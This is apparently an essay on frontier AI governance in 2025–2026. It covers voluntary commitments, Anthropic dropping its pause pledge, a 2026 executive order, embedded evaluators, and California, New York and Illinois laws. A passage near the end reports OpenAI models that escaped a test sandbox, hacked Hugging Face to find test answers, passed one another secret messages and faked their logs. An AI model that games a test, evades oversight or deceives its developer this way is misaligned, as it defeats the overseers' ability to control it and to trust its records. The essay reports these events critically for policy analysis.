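At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This came closer to a power to stop a model than anything in the White House pledges, but each company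 chose its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them.

### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator if they found enough evidence in material it had published itself by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

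The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

These scores are a better measure of what companies published than of what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have guarded its model weights well, published nothing about it and scored zero. Publishing security details can also help thieves, so even an honest company has a reason to withhold them. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so a promise about weights was a poor fit for them.

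The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. A company that attacks its own models to find flaws may have done so before it signed, and researchers have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory for comparing signatories with other developers. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to fulfil it and what they would not otherwise have done. They also want each commitment to specify the evidence that would show a company had met it. The White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their pledges in 2023.

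### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when the safeguards fall behind.

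Anthropic had dropped a smaller promise before it gave up this one. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the definition was missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up PDF that few people were likely to read.

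Version 3.0 of Anthropic's AI safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for, and that pausing alone could backfire. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes a post in which the company argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement to Business Insider, cited in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

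The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work and for Risk Reports, with procedures for publishing them and for outside review. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the aim as more transparency and accountability in its decisions. Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo had similarly kept the safety case but dropped the need for approval in 2024, although they were proposing a new duty rather than withdrawing an existing promise, as Anthropic was. The company revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

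Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Mowshowitz thought that saying Anthropic had given in to competitive pressure was too simple, but not wrong.

Anthropic's argument about a lone pause is serious and may well be correct. But the company already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company. If Anthropic had written at the start that it would pause only if others did, customers, staff and legislators could have given the promise less weight. GovAI notes that California, New York and the European Union built their frontier AI laws partly on frameworks like Anthropic's, so some of the framework's procedures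 survive in law, where the company cannot repeal them.

### When a promise to pause survives competition

An example with illustrative numbers shows what Anthropic was worried about. Larkfield, the invented company, and a rival called Brennock are each training a dangerous model and need six months to build safeguards for it. Each can pause or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome to Larkfield, then to Brennock, counting both profit and the danger as each company sees it.

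| | Brennock pauses | Brennock continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Larkfield continues** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Larkfield does better by continuing, whatever Brennock does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if Brennock pauses, and 3 instead of 0 if Brennock continues. Brennock is in the same position, so both continue and get 3, although each would get 6 if both paused. If Larkfield promises to pause and keeps its promise regardless, Brennock will continue and get 8.

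Merely seeing that Larkfield has paused does little to make Brennock pause, since Brennock still gets more by continuing. The promise has to be conditional, so suppose each company promises to pause for as long as the other does, and each decides at the start whether to go on training in secret. Let *q* be the probability that the other company discovers the secret training in time to resume before it falls behind. If Brennock keeps its promise and Larkfield cheats, Larkfield gets 3 if Brennock finds out in time and 8 if it does not, for an expected value of 3*q* + 8(1 − *q*), or 8 − 5*q*. Keeping the promise is worth 6, so Larkfield keeps it if *q* is at least 0.4.

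If *q* is only 0.2, cheating is worth 7 and the pause collapses, but if *q* is 0.6, cheating is worth 5 and the pause can hold. The required probability rises with the value of a secret head start. If that were worth 18 instead of 8, *q* would have to be at least 0.8. Each company must also expect the other to be honest, because pausing while a rival cheats is worth at most 3.

A company with a long lead has less need to watch its rival. If Larkfield were so far ahead that continuing alone would bring it only 5 and pausing alone would still leave it with 4, it should pause whatever Brennock does. Anthropic's policy seems to keep a similar exception. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

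This assumes that both companies think the danger is real. If Brennock thought the danger was negligible and valued an open race at 7, it would prefer the race to a mutual pause, and no amount of inspection would make it stop. The example also leaves out everyone else an accident would harm, whose losses are the usual reason for wanting a law.

### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration preferred voluntary testing to a law. In late May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch the President sign an order on frontier models, then abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

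*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up, among other things, a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

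The second is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The two can then choose those partners together, so that organisations such as hospitals and utilities can find and fix their weaknesses before attackers exploit them. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

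BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. A shorter period costs a developer less revenue and gives rivals less time to catch up, but it also limits what testers can find. If a test takes six weeks to build and run, a government with 30 days would have to prepare it before seeing the model.

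Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. If testers found that a model could shut down a power grid, they could ask the developer to delay it, but the order would give them no power to require a delay. The order also does not define how safe a model must be. The NSA's threshold determines only which models the government would like to see first. The clause does not bind Congress, and a later President could revoke it.

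### Can a company refuse?

Lennett put "voluntary" in quotation marks when he described the framework. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their Lawfare analysis "AI Governance by Phone Call". Critics suspect that a company cannot safely refuse a request from a government with so many other ways to hurt it. The government buys AI systems, investigates companies and controls exports, and in 2026 it sent Anthropic an export-control letter. A company that declined while its competitors took part would also stand out, and might wonder whether officials would recommend its models to hospitals and banks.

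If the pressure is real, a developer could be worse off than under a formal licence. A licence applicant can demand a decision by a deadline and challenge a refusal in court, as the *Freedman* safeguards require when the licence restrains speech. A company pressured by phone may have no decision to appeal. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not use it to hold officials to the 30 days.

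The company might still have a constitutional claim. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors could ignore the lists in theory, but the Court looked at how the commission acted in practice. The company would have to sue a government whose goodwill it needs, prove a similar threat, and persuade a judge that releasing a model is speech.

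Some evidence weighs against the suspicion. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that companies could bargain with the White House, at least collectively and before the signing. The order sets no penalty for declining to participate. A large developer may also want the government's help, since the NSA knows a lot about cyberattacks that the company does not. But a company with political friends is probably freer to decline than one in a dispute with the administration, and that is a flaw in a safety rule.

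### A promise to let evaluators in

Outside testing had been common before the order. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described inviting experts to check its safety claims and look for blind spots. But outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late. A company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and the risk depends partly on how the company monitors the model. Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model could not have caught it.

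On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and said Anthropic would take it without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

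Amodei's point about verification applies to the example of Larkfield and Brennock. Evaluators inside a company could raise *q*, the chance that a rival learns of secret training, but only if they were free to publish their findings in time for the rival to respond. A report six months later would be of little use to Brennock.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw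 from an audit.

The objection about authority is hard to answer. Banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and the supervisors' agencies can punish the banks. But METR could still expose a problem that outsiders would otherwise not know about, and withdrawing its access after an unwelcome report would embarrass Anthropic.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of commitments. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and others attended the meeting but did not sign, though Microsoft and Amazon had both signed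 the 2023 pledges.

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They should also keep the models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

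Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It also requires no reports to the public or the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards but did not adopt a common testing method or auditor. If an auditor found that the controls had failed, the board committee would be responsible for getting them fixed, and nobody outside the company could stop it from using the model in the meantime.

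Under the text, these steps could later become law. But the law firm Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a retreat. Its *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order, under which the government would examine models itself, with what Trump called corporate "self-policing".

### What the evaluators have received

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, though one of its sources said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work.

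NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic says that it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

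Other evaluators working with Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Anthropic's own criteria require independence and rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company, but a consulting firm that hopes to keep a large client has a similar reason to be lenient.

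OpenAI announced its programme, which involves four organisations, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work resembles a technical service more than an audit.

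Transluce works under tighter restrictions at OpenAI than METR does at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

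Apollo accepted different limits. According to its statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers should at least know where the gaps are.

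Safety researchers were disappointed that this fell short of Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

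Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the programme met the Accord, though it clearly fell short of what Altman had promised. The Accord asks only for an independent evaluator to assess the controls, while Altman had specified the kind of access. That detail made his promise more useful to outsiders, because they could tell when he had not kept it.

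On 3 December officials met the Accord's signatories to set dates for some of its terms. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The White House said they would also "aim to" have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance. Journalists can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but will find it harder to tell whether the auditor was free to look at anything important.

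## State laws on disclosure and audits in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned several of the industry's voluntary commitments into legal duties. The state can now sue a large frontier developer for ignoring its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will also require audits. None of the three laws lets officials stop a developer from building or releasing a model.

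### The report behind SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts to advise the state on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The group endorsed no particular bill, according to a release on the California State Senate website, but Scott Wiener used its recommendations when he revised SB 53.

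Disclosure laws respond to a dilemma that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes. AI changes so quickly that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, but waiting may expose the public to serious harm. These laws are meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices, then checks their claims about those practices.

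SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a date that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said gave the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires no audits and gives officials no power to inspect a developer's offices, computers or models.

### What developers must publish

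California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training that the developer adds to an earlier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The law places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

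Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

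Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it deals with these risks. The framework has to cover:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer tests for them
- the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors and of national, international and industry standards
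- the protection of unreleased model weights
- its response to critical safety incidents, and the internal management that makes sure staff follow the framework
- the risks of internal use, including a model getting around human oversight
- when and how it will update the framework

The developer must then comply with what it has published. But the law sets no thresholds of its own, so a cautious company binds itself to more than a careless one. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and did not forbid the change. The law does make it harder for a developer to go back on a promise quietly, as Anthropic had done with a smaller one in 2025.

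A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer's report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Larkfield, the invented company with the hacking-capable model, could therefore publish its report on the morning of the release, without giving anyone a chance to object beforehand.

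A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer sends the governor's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. It sends the summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers may redact public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation even if it is wrong.

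### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
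- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The first three require actual harm, and only the fourth can give the state a warning beforehand.

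A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

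California's new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who discovers a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation of the disclosure rules, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller developers have duties but face no fine. Even for a large developer, the sum is small. If a week's delay cost Larkfield $5 million, the maximum fine would equal the cost of less than a day and a half of delay. Bad publicity, or the risk of being caught in a false statement, is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

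The attorney general has to prove a violation in court, which is the main limit on the regulator. Only the legislature can change the definitions of a frontier model or a large developer, though the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year from 2027.

### The first year in practice

The best-known companies already published most of the documents that SB 53 required. The legislature acknowledged this in the law, but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It is therefore hard to tell how much of what OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 was due to SB 53. The law's clearer effect was that outsiders could now accuse a company of breaking the law, when before they could only accuse it of breaking its promises.

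In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, against dangers like deception and sabotage, and that the company had apparently not put them in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that high cyber risk alone did not trigger the extra safeguards, as it had explained in its safety report for the model.

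The attorney general has announced no penalty over the complaint. The complaint shows that promises companies write for themselves can be hard to enforce, since it is harder to prove that a company broke an unclear promise. But the clarification was useful, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to the clearer version next time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, seemed to agree at a hearing on August 10, when she said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

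### Why the Hugging Face attack went unreported

Her committee held that hearing because of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for them, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

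Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been hurt, and nobody had shown damage close to $1 billion. The only kind of incident that could still apply was the fourth, a model that deceives its developer.

The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reads it as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. METR's investigation later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state's better argument rests on the law's other condition, that the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, since breaking into one software company is far from a catastrophe. Still, a group of models hiding an attack from their developer is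 very close to what an early warning system should catch.

The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to the same article, the law also did not cover incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

There is no public information on whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries about internal use and the reports from employees. The summaries might be the most revealing, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, but the report will combine the incidents and omit names. It may contain very little if no developer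 has had to report anything.

Outsiders know about the attack mostly from Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators whom OpenAI let in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. A state with inspection powers would not have needed to accept those terms.

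California does have other laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He said developers had a legal responsibility to ensure their models did not carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. The subpoena does not mean the state has found a violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

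Officials elsewhere also acted without a frontier AI law. In an August letter published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated as intended. Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it. If he wins, the court will have used a power under general law that is stronger than any in SB 53.

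Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good case, because the bill counted a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The company would have had 72 hours to report it. OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, asked the state in August to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*; Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may well have sincerely changed its mind, but it was also under investigation, and a stricter law would bind its competitors too.

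### New York's faster deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the act with California's approach. Safety frameworks and transparency reports must now contain the same things in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

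New York still gives developers much less time than California to report an incident, 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But the kinds of critical safety incident that IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists for New York match those in California's law. If New York's officials interpreted the definition as California's did, developers would not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

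The more important difference may be a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the office will oversee the law and receive developers' reports. The office can also write rules, which may let it clarify a vague duty without waiting for the legislature, but it could not lawfully use them to create a licence that the statute does not authorise. The state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal (2025) called these stakes "modest".

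### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. The act closely follows the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as a national standard built by states, which it calls "reverse federalism".

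Illinois adds an audit requirement. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check that it is complying, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law also has rules on the auditor's access to information, keeping records and publishing the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

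An audit can find things that a published report leaves out. Suppose Larkfield commits in its framework to testing its models' hacking abilities every three months. Its public report could describe two tests and not mention that staff had skipped the other two. An auditor with access to the internal records could discover the skipped tests, and the attorney general could then sue. In California, the state would probably learn about them only from a whistleblower.

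However, an auditor who checks compliance with a company's own framework may not find out whether the company is safe. If Larkfield had promised only one test a year, it would pass the audit by running one. The outside audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness. AI audits may do better if frameworks contain promises specific enough to check, but a company that expects an audit has a reason to make its promises vaguer.

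### Private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed that the government authorise private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers regularly. Joining would be voluntary. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for damages when a customer misused its model.

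Supporters hope that private bodies would hire better experts than an agency can and update their standards faster. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a negligent body's authority, and the developers it had certified would lose their protection. That gives each developer a reason to prefer a body with a good reputation. This deterrent works only if the government can recognise negligence before a disaster, which requires some of the expertise the plan was supposed to make unnecessary. People harmed by a model would also lose a claim against the company most able to pay.

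As introduced in California by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and that certified developers receive some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, a bill from Bauer-Kahan in the same year, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish a list of them and take complaints about misconduct. Developers could use the list to find auditors, but not to judge their competence unless the state also tested them.

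Illinois fines a developer that has no auditor, while Ball's plan rewards one that submits to a regulator. The reward is worth most to a developer that expects to be sued, so one that thinks lawsuits against it would fail has little reason to join.

### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose one of only a few possible clients. The law calls for auditors to be independent, and amendments clarified what qualifications they need and what an audit must cover. The Daily Herald reports that these amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic. Anthropic, which the law will regulate, therefore had some influence over the rules for its own auditors. This is common in lawmaking, and the company's concerns about confidentiality may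 have been reasonable.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy.

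Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were above it. The new auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment shows that auditors can report much more honestly under different rules, but because the economists changed several things at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

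The United States partly adopted this reform for financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 from auditing Enron and slightly more from other work for the company, which collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required the lead audit partner to change every five years and created a board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but a committee of outside directors must now hire them.

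Illinois could borrow from both examples by creating a fund to pay auditors whom the state assigns, similar to the fees SB 315 already charges large developers to cover the cost of running the law. Repeating the auditor's work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the smoke from the same chimney, because a second auditor may not get the same answer about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. Checking whether a promised test took place would be much easier.

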